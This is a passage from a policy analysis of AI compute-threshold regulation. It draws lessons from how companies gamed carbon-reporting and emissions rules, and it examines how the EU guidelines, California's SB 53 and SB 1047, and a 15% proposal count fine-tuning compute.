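Anyone who prefers a different boundary can add up different rows. The final training run comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same figure that Erben and colleagues' rule gives. All the compute used before release comes to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. These sums should exclude inference, because it grows for as long as people use the model, and a training total plus one month of inference would have no clear meaning.

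The rows outside the trigger would help a regulator notice when compute moves across the boundary. Suppose the lab's next model has only 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the rows that count, but its teacher took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The model is below the threshold, but the regulator has a good reason to look at it, and the European Commission could designate it anyway. After a few years, regulators could also compare each row with models' test results to see which kinds of compute correlate with greater capability. That would give them evidence for moving the boundary, which is now scarce.

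As in carbon reporting, the lab might be tempted to net the figure, here by dividing the teacher's compute among the three models that learned from it. That would cut the figure in this table to about 7 × 10^24. As with a shared pre-training run, the lab should report the full figure in each disclosure and state how many models share it.

Disclosure would also have to begin well below the trigger. If labs had to publish the table only for models above 10^25 FLOP, a lab could avoid publishing it by moving enough compute into the uncounted rows, and the table would be missing for the models where it was most useful. The EU could add the table to the technical documentation it already requires from providers of models above its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Small providers could use rough estimates, since a 30% error in the experiments row would not change anyone's legal duties.

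Regulators would still have to choose which rows trigger the law. Under Scope 2, publishing a stricter figure did little to restrain companies while a more lenient one decided whether they had met their goals. Companies have had to publish location-based totals since 2015, but they could count certificates towards their SBTi targets, and cheap certificates supplied much of the progress they reported. A compute disclosure would have the same weakness unless regulators could act on the wider figures, as the Commission can through its power to designate models.

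### Advertising, confusion and trade secrets

Companies that publish several figures tend to advertise the most flattering one. Mooldijk and Fraser found that Apple puts its market-based manufacturing emissions in the main part of its environmental report and the location-based figure, which is four times as large, in an annex. AI developers would probably do something similar, although the flattering figure would vary. A lab that wants to look efficient would quote its final training run, while one raising money for data centres might prefer its largest total. A law could require anyone who quotes one figure to publish all the others with it. Selective quoting would also do less damage than in carbon reporting, where voluntary figures work largely by influencing customers and investors. A compute threshold works through a regulator, who would have all the figures.

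Several figures can also confuse people. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 TWG Meeting* (2025) lists, among the reasons for revising Scope 2, inconsistencies that made companies hard to compare and discouraged governments from using the figures in mandatory rules. Some of this would carry over to compute, since journalists would compare one lab's final training run with another's total. But companies seem to have become used to reporting two electricity figures. Even the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an American professional body that warned the Protocol against undermining established ways of buying renewable power, asked it to keep the two methods distinct. Much of the confusion in Scope 2 also comes from disagreement over what a certificate means, and a row for experiments or synthetic data would involve no equivalent disagreement.

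Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a rival who knew that the model in the table had 100 billion parameters could divide 6 × 10^24 by 2 × 10^11 and learn that it handles about 30 trillion tokens a month. The rival could then roughly estimate the model's revenue by multiplying by the lab's published prices. The split between pre-training and reinforcement learning might be even more useful to a competitor, because it shows which methods the lab believes in.

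The lab could give exact figures to the regulator in confidence and publish only broad bands, with boundaries at 10^24, 3 × 10^24, 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training and fine-tuning would then fall in the same band, so a rival couldn't tell how the lab had divided its compute between them. The public would still see that training the teacher took more compute than any other item before release. The lab could publish the inference row a year late, when it would reveal less about current sales. But a lab could double the compute reported in one row without leaving its band, so outside researchers would have to rely on the regulator to notice gradual changes.

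## How companies have exploited the boundaries of carbon reporting

Casper and colleagues predict that developers will move compute into whatever category a rule leaves out. Economists have tested similar predictions on factories, power stations and cars, where regulators have set boundaries for decades and often have good data on both sides of them. Their studies show that many companies exploit a boundary when doing so is profitable, and that their methods depend on what the rule rewards. None of the studies involves an AI developer, so they can't show whether any lab has deliberately kept a model's training below a compute threshold.

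### Moving production out of California

At the start of 2013, California put a price on industrial carbon emissions. Power plants and factories that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year needed allowances, as in the EU's system. No other state priced industrial emissions, so a company with refineries in both California and Texas could avoid some of the cost by shifting production to Texas.

*Real effects of climate policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) tested whether companies did this, using data on 2,806 industrial plants owned by 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. It used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change at affected plants with the change at unaffected plants over the same period. If emissions rise by 2% at the affected plants and by 10% at the others, the estimated effect of the policy is a cut of about 8%, assuming emissions in both groups would otherwise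 have changed at the same rate.

Companies' responses depended on how easily they could raise money. Those with poor access to finance, judged by measures such as size and credit rating before 2009, cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to their plants in other states. Those other plants increased their emissions by 29% relative to plants whose owners had no operations in California. Companies with good access to finance did not measurably change their emissions in either place. Bartram and colleagues explain that a company that can borrow freely keeps every profitable plant running, even if one becomes less profitable. A company that can't borrow freely has to choose which plants to run, and a new cost in California affects that choice. The companies with poor access to finance mostly shifted work to similar plants with spare capacity, and their total emissions rose by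 as much as 21%.

The 33% figure exaggerates the cut in California. The comparison plants belonged to the same companies and were taking on the extra work, so each tonne that moved lowered emissions in California and raised them in the comparison group. With stricter controls for trends within each industry, the two estimates fall to 28% and 18%, and the second is only weakly significant. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because only 70 of the 511 companies had plants both in California and elsewhere, and roughly half of those had poor access to finance. But when Bartram and colleagues repeated the test as if Texas or Louisiana had introduced the policy, the pattern disappeared, which makes a coincidence less likely. *Intrafirm Leakage* reports that companies under US ozone rules similarly offset cuts at regulated plants by polluting more at unregulated ones.

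An AI lab would gain little from moving its computers this way, since the EU's rules apply to any model on its market, wherever the developer trained it. It could instead move compute from a counted activity to an uncounted one, such as from training to making reusable data, which Erben and colleagues' rule would not count. That could be easier than moving production between refineries, because the same chips can do both jobs without being moved. California's experience also suggests that a lab short of money would be more likely to do this than one that can easily afford the duties.

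### Whether disclosure alone has the same effect

Compute thresholds don't put a price on each FLOP, so studies of emissions disclosure may be a better guide than studies of carbon prices. Several of the disclosure studies are encouraging.

Sorabh Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* found that industrial sites cut their emissions by 7.9% after the US reporting programme published their data. Companies apparently used the figures to compare their sites with those of their peers, and worried that legislation might follow. Tomar is unsure whether measuring emissions and reporting them privately to the regulator would have had any effect. This evidence favours publication, although the comparison isn't ideal. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) point out in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* that an earlier version of the study compared the American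 sites with Canadian ones under a different reporting regime, and had only one year of data from before publication.

*Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (2026) examined disclosure laws in 45 countries between 2000 and 2023 and found that they reduced companies' emission intensity by 7.5%. Government rules tended to work better than stock exchange rules. Intensity measures emissions relative to the size of a business, so a growing company can lower its intensity while emitting more.

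Unlike Tomar, Yang and colleagues could compare power plants on both sides of the reporting programme's 25,000-tonne threshold, because the US government already collected emissions data from plants too small for the programme. Between 2004 and 2018, plants in the programme cut their emissions per megawatt-hour by 7% relative to plants outside it, and by 10% if their owners were publicly traded. But companies that owned plants of both kinds increased the emission rate at their smaller plants outside the programme by between 25% and 56%. In the journal version of the study, Yang and colleagues report that the reduction does not hold for companies as a whole.

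Both results can be true. Tomar studied industrial sites that had to report, so the study couldn't detect emissions that moved to sites that didn't. Yang and colleagues' percentages also don't show that total emissions rose. If output stays the same, a 56% increase at a plant that emits 10,000 tonnes adds 5,600 tonnes, while a 7% cut at one that emits 500,000 tonnes removes 35,000.

The benefits of emissions disclosure carry over to compute less well than the harms. A power company that sees its rivals' figures and cuts its own emissions does some good, but a lab that reduces its compute total hasn't necessarily made its model safer. Publishing compute totals mainly gives labs a reason to move work to where nobody counts it, though publishing other things they have to disclose, such as their safety frameworks, could still put pressure on them.

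### Selling the plant to a partner

Companies can also move an activity out of their accounts by selling it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, examined 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. They used a federal inventory of toxic chemicals, so their results concern local pollution, not carbon. For each chemical, they compared releases before and after a sale with releases at plants that were not sold, and found no difference. The buyers and sellers didn't clean up their other plants either.

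Companies that sold polluting plants still benefited. Their scores from agencies that rate companies on environmental and social conduct rose by 22% of a standard deviation. The chance that the EPA took action against them fell by four to eight percentage points, compared with an average of 7.4%. Part of that fall is unsurprising, since the seller no longer owned a plant that inspectors might visit, but selling plants that didn't release toxic chemicals brought neither benefit. An environmental scandal nearly doubled the chance that a company would sell a polluting plant.

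The buyers were more likely to be private companies, which face less scrutiny from investors. They often already had a supply contract or joint venture with the seller, so the seller could keep using the plant's output. Duchin and colleagues call this a "cosmetic redrawing of firm boundaries". Their data can't establish each seller's motive, and some may have wanted only to reduce their legal risk, but the result was the same for a regulator trying to reduce pollution.

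Duchin and colleagues recommend that regulators and rating agencies count pollution along a company's whole supply chain. Companies can also outsource pollution without selling assets, by switching suppliers. Suppliers affected by California's carbon price became more likely to lose customers, and emissions rose in their former customers' supply chains. Counting supply-chain emissions may not stop this. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a theoretical study, finds a good reason to require companies to disclose both Scope 1 and Scope 3 emissions, but also shows that this disclosure can itself push emissions into other jurisdictions.

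A lab could copy the plant sellers by turning its data-generation team into a separate company and buying the data back. Casper and colleagues would count the work of formal partners together, and the evidence on plant sales supports this because the buyers often had business ties to the sellers. An auditor looking for missing compute could start with a lab's suppliers, especially any that used to be part of the lab.

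### Making more waste in order to destroy it

Carbon credits gave some factories a reason to pollute more. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a project in one industrialised country could earn a credit for each tonne of emissions it prevented and sell the credit to another country, which could then emit a tonne more. Some chemical plants produce the waste gases sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) and HFC-23, which warm the planet thousands of times as much as the same weight of CO2. A plant that destroyed a tonne of either gas could earn thousands of credits, and destroying it often cost less than the credits were worth.

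The researchers Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied four Russian plants that earned credits this way. One of them had produced about 2 tonnes of waste SF6 for every 100 tonnes it made to sell. Once it could earn credits, it produced 16.9 tonnes. To see why, suppose destroying a tonne of SF6 earned 20,000 credits and each sold for €20, roughly the price in 2008. For every 100 tonnes of product, the plant's income from credits would have risen from €800,000 to almost €6.8 million.

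A credit is meant to reward a plant for emitting less than its baseline, the amount it would have emitted without the scheme. These plants inflated the baseline by making extra waste, then earned credits for destroying it. The harm came when countries bought the credits and used them in place of cutting their own emissions. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports Schneider's estimate that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that they earned 54 million in total, so by that estimate more than half were excess.

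The sample is only four plants, with no comparison group of similar plants that couldn't earn credits. But the plants' useful output did not rise in line with their waste, and it is hard to think of another reason for a plant to become eight times as wasteful just when waste became valuable. Oversight was also weak. Yeo reports that three of the plants lost the safeguards meant to stop them from creating extra waste to earn credits, and the fourth never had any. Governments approved projects in their own countries, and 97% of the scheme's credits involved no international check.

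Compute laws don't pay developers for using less than a baseline, so this mechanism has no direct counterpart. The closest is the European Commission's test for companies that modify someone else's model, which compares the compute they use to modify it with a third of the original model's. An original developer that overstated its compute would raise this limit for its customers, but it has little reason to do so because it would also bring itself closer to the 10^25 threshold. The danger would become real if lawmakers rewarded particular kinds of compute. For instance, if a law required labs to use a tenth of their compute for safety research, a lab could meet the target by running its safety experiments wastefully.

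### Passing the test without saving the fuel

European carmakers gamed the CO2 ratings of their cars. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average rating of the cars each maker sold, and it began enforcing the limit in 2012. Several governments also tied their car taxes to these ratings. No carmaker met the limit when the EU announced it, and makers that left their fleets unchanged would have faced fines averaging €1,250 per car.

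A car's rating came from a laboratory test in which a driver ran it on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. Carmakers funded the test facilities, and the rules were very open to interpretation. Carmakers could remove the side mirrors, tape over the seams in the bodywork and overinflate the tyres.

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied the effects of this gaming. The 2019 version of the paper compared official fuel consumption ratings with the fuel records of more than 250,000 Dutch drivers, who entered their mileage each time they filled up. Cars built before 2007 used slightly more fuel than their ratings implied, and the gap was fairly stable. For 2014 models the gap averaged more than 50%, so a car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres would use over 6. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement in ratings since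 the policy began was false, so a driver whose car's rating improved by 2 litres saved only about 0.7.

Most of these people drove company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less carefully than other motorists. That could overstate the gap in every year, but it wouldn't explain why the gap grew. A more serious limitation is that the study has no unregulated European cars for comparison, so it relies on the fact that the gap started to grow when the policy arrived.

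Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers probably gained from the gaming. Carmakers saved money by not making real improvements, and the resulting lower prices helped buyers more than the misleading ratings hurt them. Regulators therefore can't count on customers to complain. An AI lab's customers would have even less reason to object to an understated compute figure, because it doesn't affect how well the model works for them.

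Compute thresholds can also miss what lawmakers care about, as OpenAI's o1 showed. But developers look for efficient methods whether or not there is a threshold, so a growing gap between compute and ability isn't evidence of gaming in the way that a growing gap between cars' official and on-road fuel use is. Researchers also can't measure a model's true ability as reliably as they can measure the fuel a car burns on the road.

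The closest AI equivalent of the European car test is a capability test that the developer runs or pays for. The American car rules specify the test vehicle and procedure in much more detail than the European rules do. They also require makers to report every valid test and average the results, so a maker can't repeat the test until it gets a good score. A regulator could apply the same rule to tests of AI models, where results vary from one attempt to the next.

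### Stopping just short of the line

The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy gets worse. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. If carmakers ignored these thresholds, about as many models would fall just below each one as just above it. An unusually large number on the favourable side, called bunching, suggests that companies are aiming for the threshold.

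Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, looked for bunching among the cars taxed between 1991 and 2009. They found 249 models with ratings right next to a step, and 150 of them were on the cheaper side. If each model had an even chance of landing on either side, the expected number would be 124.5, with a standard deviation of

√(249 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.9

A count of 150 is more than three standard deviations above the expected number, and a count at least that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. If all the extra models came from just below a step, carmakers moved about one in five of the models that would otherwise have landed there.

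To check whether the pattern could have a technical cause, Sallee and Slemrod looked at cars efficient enough to avoid the tax and at light trucks, which are exempt. Neither group bunched at the same decimals. Among the taxed cars, models that sold well bunched more, which makes sense if a modification costs about the same however many cars it applies to. Some very expensive cars didn't bunch at all, perhaps because a few hundred dollars meant little to their buyers.

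Carmakers had several cheap ways to gain a tenth of a mile per gallon, such as low-friction lubricants or a small spoiler. Some manual cars make the driver shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds, apparently to reduce the tax, and owners can buy kits to disable the feature. These changes can save a little real fuel. The ratings alone don't show which models carmakers adjusted or how.

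Factories do something similar with estimates of future pollution. The US Clean Air Act imposes stricter rules on plants whose potential emissions of certain pollutants reach a threshold, usually 100 tons a year. Potential emissions are an engineering estimate of what a plant could emit, given its equipment and any limits on its operating hours. This estimate resembles a developer's compute forecast more closely than a car test does.

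In preliminary slides titled *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) found substantial bunching below these thresholds in the records of 46,348 facilities. Their model implies that, apart from random error, no plant would choose potential emissions between 100 and about 124 tons. Potential emissions triggered the rules, but plants near the thresholds actually emitted only about a fifth of their potential. Plants above the thresholds also faced noticeably more enforcement, which gave owners another reason to stay below. The researchers interpret the bunching as large plants shrinking to avoid regulation, but their estimates are unfinished, and nearly half of the records come from Illinois.

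Of these mechanisms, bunching has the clearest counterpart in compute rules. A developer planning a run of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it to 9.9 × 10^24 and lose very little capability. It could also keep the planned run and choose a lower estimate of how efficiently its chips worked. Either way, it would avoid the presumption of systemic risk.

A site in the US emissions reporting programme can stop reporting only after five years in a row below 25,000 tonnes, or three below 15,000, which makes it harder to benefit from a small reduction. A similar rule wouldn't work for a threshold that applies to each AI model separately, because every new model starts its own count, but it could work for Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-level rule, under which a lab might otherwise delay some spending to escape coverage for a year.

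### What a public register could show

Public data made many of these studies possible. Tomar relied on data from the federal emissions programme that EPA has proposed to dismantle, as did Bartram and colleagues. Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*, warn that the proposal would end or severely delay this data collection.

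A public register of declared compute would let researchers check whether AI models bunch just below regulatory thresholds. It would have to include models well below each threshold, since a list of models above 10^25 FLOP can't reveal a cluster just underneath. It would also need fairly exact figures. The broad bands that could protect trade secrets would hide bunching, because models trained with 3.1 × 10^24 and 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would fall in the same band. The regulator could instead keep the exact figures confidential and publish only the number of models in each narrow range around the threshold.

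Even with a good register, researchers might need years to tell whether models bunch below the threshold, because few models are close to 10^25 FLOP. Suppose ten models fall within 10% of the threshold. If each is equally likely to land on either side, eight or more would fall below it by chance about 5% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time. Researchers could therefore detect very strong bunching quite soon. But if the bunching were as mild as the carmakers', with about 60% of models on the favourable side, they would need around 70 models to distinguish it from chance with the usual level of confidence.

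Developers also train more small models than large ones, so slightly more models would probably fall below any given number than above it. To allow for this, researchers could make the same comparison at a figure that no law uses, such as 3 × 10^25, much as Sallee and Slemrod did with untaxed vehicles. They could also look at models from before the threshold existed, if developers were willing to declare those too.

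If bunching did appear, the regulator would next need to find out whether developers were using less compute or leaving some of it out of their reports. A model that was really trained with less compute should usually be about as capable as others with the same declared total. If the models just below the threshold were consistently more capable than that, their developers might have left some compute out. They might also have used better data or methods, so the regulator would need to check their records before drawing a conclusion.

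A search for bunching would not reveal compute that had moved into uncounted activities. Yang and colleagues could detect that kind of shift only because they had figures for plants outside the reporting programme, so the register would also need to include the uncounted rows of the sample disclosure.

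## Fine-tuning and other changes to an existing model

Suppose a lab trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's main threshold, and later trains it further with another 2 × 10^24. Or suppose the lab publishes the model and another company does the same extra training. The two finished models could be identical, each trained with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers have to decide whether the extra training counts and which company is responsible for the total.

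### The EU's one-third test

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as work on the same model, even after release. The lab therefore has to keep monitoring its total compute, which in this example passes 10^25 FLOP halfway through the extra training.

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, it used 22% of that compute, so the second company doesn't have a provider's duties.

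The test is relative because the same fine-tuning job takes more compute on a larger model. If a company retrains all the parameters on ordinary text, the compute for both the original training and the retraining follows the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. P is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the test becomes whether the company used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

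If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for one without. The second company in the example would then face a limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it exceeds sixty times over. Whether its modification makes it a provider therefore depends on whether the lab has disclosed its figures. The fallback limit is usually lower than one based on the real figure, so companies have a good reason to ask the lab for it. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the draft guidelines used 10^22 where the final ones use 10^23, which would have made the limit lower still.

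A company that passes the test normally has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original provider couldn't have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

A modified model's total includes the compute that went into the original, so if the second company added 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, it would become the provider of a model with a total of 1.21 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. If it added between 10^24 and 3 × 10^24, the total would still be above the threshold, but the company wouldn't be a provider and the lab's own total would remain 9 × 10^24. On a literal reading of the guidelines, nobody would then have the duties that come with systemic risk. The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a series of modifications. Three companies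 could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider.

The Commission's simple count, for models without systemic risk, doesn't specify whether a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning count as contributing directly to parameter updates. A company that used 10^24 FLOP on updates and 3 × 10^24 on attempts would be at 11% of the original model's compute in the example if the attempts are excluded, or 44% if they are included.

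### Fine-tuning in Californian law

California's SB 53 covers a developer that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a foundation model. The total includes compute for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and other material changes, with no percentage test. But the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, mentions only changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

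Both models in the example are far below that threshold, but if every figure were ten times larger, it would matter who is responsible for the original training. A lab that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then added 2 × 10^25 would have used 1.1 × 10^26, so the law would cover it. A company that downloaded the model and did the same extra training would have used only 2 × 10^25 itself. The wording suggests the law wouldn't cover that company, although a court might decide that the original training run counts whoever paid for it.

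SB 53 also requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial and must explain their criteria in their published safety frameworks. This approach is flexible, but if two labs made the same change, only one might have to report it.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. That compute threshold was 30% of the bill's main one, close to the EU's one-third, but it was fixed regardless of how much compute the original model had used. For an original model trained with 10^27 operations, it would have been only 3% of the original training compute.

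The fine-tuning clause applied only if the original model was already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, conclude that a developer could apparently have trained a model with fewer than 10^26 operations and then passed that threshold through fine-tuning without the bill applying. The bill would not have covered even the larger version of the example, whoever did the extra training.

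### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos were mainly concerned with President Biden's executive order, which didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. They didn't want to count all of it, because most fine-tuning took very little compute and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed counting fine-tuning only once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, either in a single round or in total, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rule by splitting the work into stages.

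They based the percentage on data from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of scaling laws. Loss, or prediction error, had a standard deviation of about 1% in that study, so they treated a fall of 2% as the smallest improvement that is unlikely to be noise. They then assumed that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Multiplying the loss by 0.98 therefore means multiplying the compute by

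0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The calculation has a serious weakness because it applies the exponent of about 0.15 to the total loss. In Chinchilla's fitted formula, the exponent applies only to the loss above a minimum of about 1.69, which no amount of compute can remove because text is never fully predictable. The formula gives the Chinchilla model itself a total loss of about 1.94, so more compute can remove at most 0.25. Cutting the total by 2%, or about 0.039, means cutting the removable part by 16%, which takes 0.84^(−1/0.15), or about 3.2 times the original compute. On this reading, the smallest detectable improvement requires adding more than 200% of the original compute, not 14.4%.

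The Chinchilla data also come from pre-training, so they can't show how much a model gains from fine-tuning on carefully chosen examples. And an improvement that researchers can detect isn't necessarily one that regulators should worry about. Pistillo and Villalobos's practical argument is stronger. At their estimate of $100 million for 10^26 operations, fine-tuning such a model past the 15% line would cost over $15 million, so the rule wouldn't affect individuals and small organisations.

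| Rule | The original lab does the extra training | Another company does it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, original compute known | Total of 1.1 × 10^25, so the EU presumes systemic risk | 22% of the original, so the company does not become a provider |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | Does not arise | Above 3.3 × 10^22, so the company becomes a provider |
| SB 53 | Below 10^26, so not covered | Below 10^26, so not covered |
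| SB 53, all figures ten times larger | Total of 1.1 × 10^26, so covered | The company's own 2 × 10^25 is too low, so probably not covered |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), at either size | Apparently not covered, because the original is below 10^26 | The same |
| 15% proposal, applied to the EU threshold | 22%, so it counts, and the total is above 10^25 | The same |

### What reinforcement learning now adds

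DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released soon after OpenAI's o1, is a better-documented case of a large gain from extra training. According to Epoch AI, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about how much compute that took. Epoch AI puts it at 20% of the original model's pre-training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 3.75%, based on 100,000 hours of chip time. Only Epoch AI's figure would make the extra training count under the 15% rule, and neither figure reaches the EU's one-third threshold.

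The same study found that gains from reinforcement learning follow a curve that levels off:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the model's score before reinforcement learning, R is its score after C FLOP of reinforcement learning, and A is the score it would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 10^23 FLOP and B is 1. The first 10^23 FLOP raises its score by 20 points, the next 2 × 10^23 by 10, and the next 6 × 10^23 by 6. The gain per FLOP can therefore vary greatly within a single run, and a percentage test does not account for where on the curve training stopped.

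The gain also depends on the original model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) fits one formula to both stages of training. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pre-training loss scored higher. Models that had seen more pre-training data also improved faster, except on easy tests where strong models were already close to the maximum score. Adding 5% more compute to a strong model may therefore matter more than adding 5% to a weak one.

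The study also found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. If developers allocate compute this way, their additions will grow relative to pre-training. Some companies already add far more than a third. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive saying that only about a quarter of the finished model's compute came from Kimi.

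Cursor therefore added about three times the original compute, which is nine times what the EU's test requires. If Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, Composer 2's total is above 10^25. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor built the successor, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi model by continuing pre-training on code and then using reinforcement learning. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the compute at 85%.

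The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies modifying a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Most fine-tuning probably still does not make a company a provider, but becoming one may not remain exceptional among companies that build their main product on an open model.

### Adding up burdens or tracing effects

A small amount of added compute can change a model more than a large amount does, so a rule based on total compute will often give a different result from one based on what the last step changed. Practitioners of life-cycle assessment have argued over a similar choice for decades. An attributional assessment assigns a product its share of the emissions from the activities behind it. A consequential assessment estimates how much a decision changes total emissions, including emissions from activities with no physical link to the product. The GHG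 Protocol's planned physical inventory and impact statement differ in much the same way.

Biofuels show how much an emissions estimate can change when it includes indirect effects. *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change* (Searchinger et al., 2008) starts with a conventional estimate for ethanol made from American maize of 74 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule of fuel, 20% less than the 92 grams for petrol. It then estimates the effects of American farmers diverting maize to fuel. Grain prices would rise, and farmers around the world would clear forest and grassland to replace the lost food. By the paper's estimate, the carbon released from that land, spread over 30 years, would add 104 grams per megajoule and bring ethanol's emissions to almost twice those of petrol.

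The size of that addition depends heavily on the economic model. *Effects of US Maize Ethanol on Global Land Use and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Hertel and colleagues, 2010) allowed for more of the ways that farmers and consumers respond to higher prices, and estimated only 27 grams. Adding this to the original 74 gives 101 grams, about a tenth more than petrol. The two estimates of the addition differ by a factor of almost four, but with either one ethanol emits more than petrol, which reverses the attributional result.

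In *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate-Change Mitigation Benefits Misleads Policy Makers* (2014), Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig argued that subtracting one product's attributional footprint from another's doesn't show what a policy will achieve, because it assumes that the new product simply replaces the old one and nothing else changes. Dale and Kim replied by asking whether anyone could test a consequential prediction in the real world. Nobody can observe, for example, a world in which the United States made no ethanol. Suh and Yang added in *On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA* (2014) that consequential models also rest on simplifying assumptions, so practitioners can't take for granted that these models are more accurate than attributional ones.

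A compute total is an attributional account, since it records what developers used to make a model. It counts a FLOP used to teach the model to reason the same as one used to teach it to write in a friendlier tone. The one-third test is meant to find modifications with large effects, but it also measures only the compute used. Suppose one company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to teach Icelandic and Welsh to the model in the example, while another uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning and makes the model much better at hacking. Only the first company's modification uses enough compute to meet the test.

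Dale and Kim's objection is much weaker here. The original model usually still exists, so a tester can run it alongside the modified one and compare them. The tester can then attribute the effect to the modification without dividing credit between the two companies. There might be no correct way to divide it, because the gain from reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the pre-training.

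### Comparing the model before and after

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the modified model with the original. Testers would rate both models in four cognitive domains, then add up the absolute differences between their scores. For example, if the original scored 5, 4, 3 and 4, and the modified model scored 5, 4.5, 4 and 4, the distance between them would be 1.5. The modified model would count as new if the distance exceeded a limit, which the study leaves to policymakers. The result would be the same whichever company did the extra training.

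They chose this measure partly because it adds up over time. If one modification raises a score by half a point and a later one raises it by another half, the total distance is one point. As long as testers keep comparing with the first version, a company can't avoid the limit by working in stages. But the measure gives a lost ability the same weight as a gained one, so removing a model's ability to design pathogens could make it count as a new model and create more paperwork for the company.

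A second method compares the models' answers to individual questions, so it can detect differences between models that have the same overall score but get different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad ratings because the law concerns general-purpose models, and a comparison of answers depends more on which questions the testers choose. For systemic risk, though, a narrow change may be what matters. Extra training in virology might barely affect four broad scores but change many answers on a virology test.

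Neither ability scores nor compute would reliably show that a company had removed a model's refusals. The model might be no more capable than before but would now answer requests it used to refuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding measures of a model's tendencies to its ability ratings but leave the details for later work.

### What would justify a percentage

Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe an experiment that could connect compute to behaviour. Researchers would apply one training method in different amounts to several models and measure how much each model's ratings changed. If compute predicted the change well enough, regulators could convert a limit on behavioural change into a limit on compute. They would need to repeat the experiment for each common method, because some methods need much less compute than others to produce the same change.

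For example, researchers could take ten models of different sizes and give copies of each 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% more compute, using further pre-training for one set and reinforcement learning for another. Suppose regulators treated a distance of 1 as significant. If almost every modification below 5% stayed within that distance and most larger ones exceeded it, a 5% rule would be easy to defend. If some 1% modifications moved the ratings by 2 while some 30% modifications barely moved them, no single percentage would work.

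The experiment should include the most efficient methods available, since a company trying to stay under the limit would use them. It should measure dangerous skills as well as general ability. Researchers would have to repeat it as methods improve.

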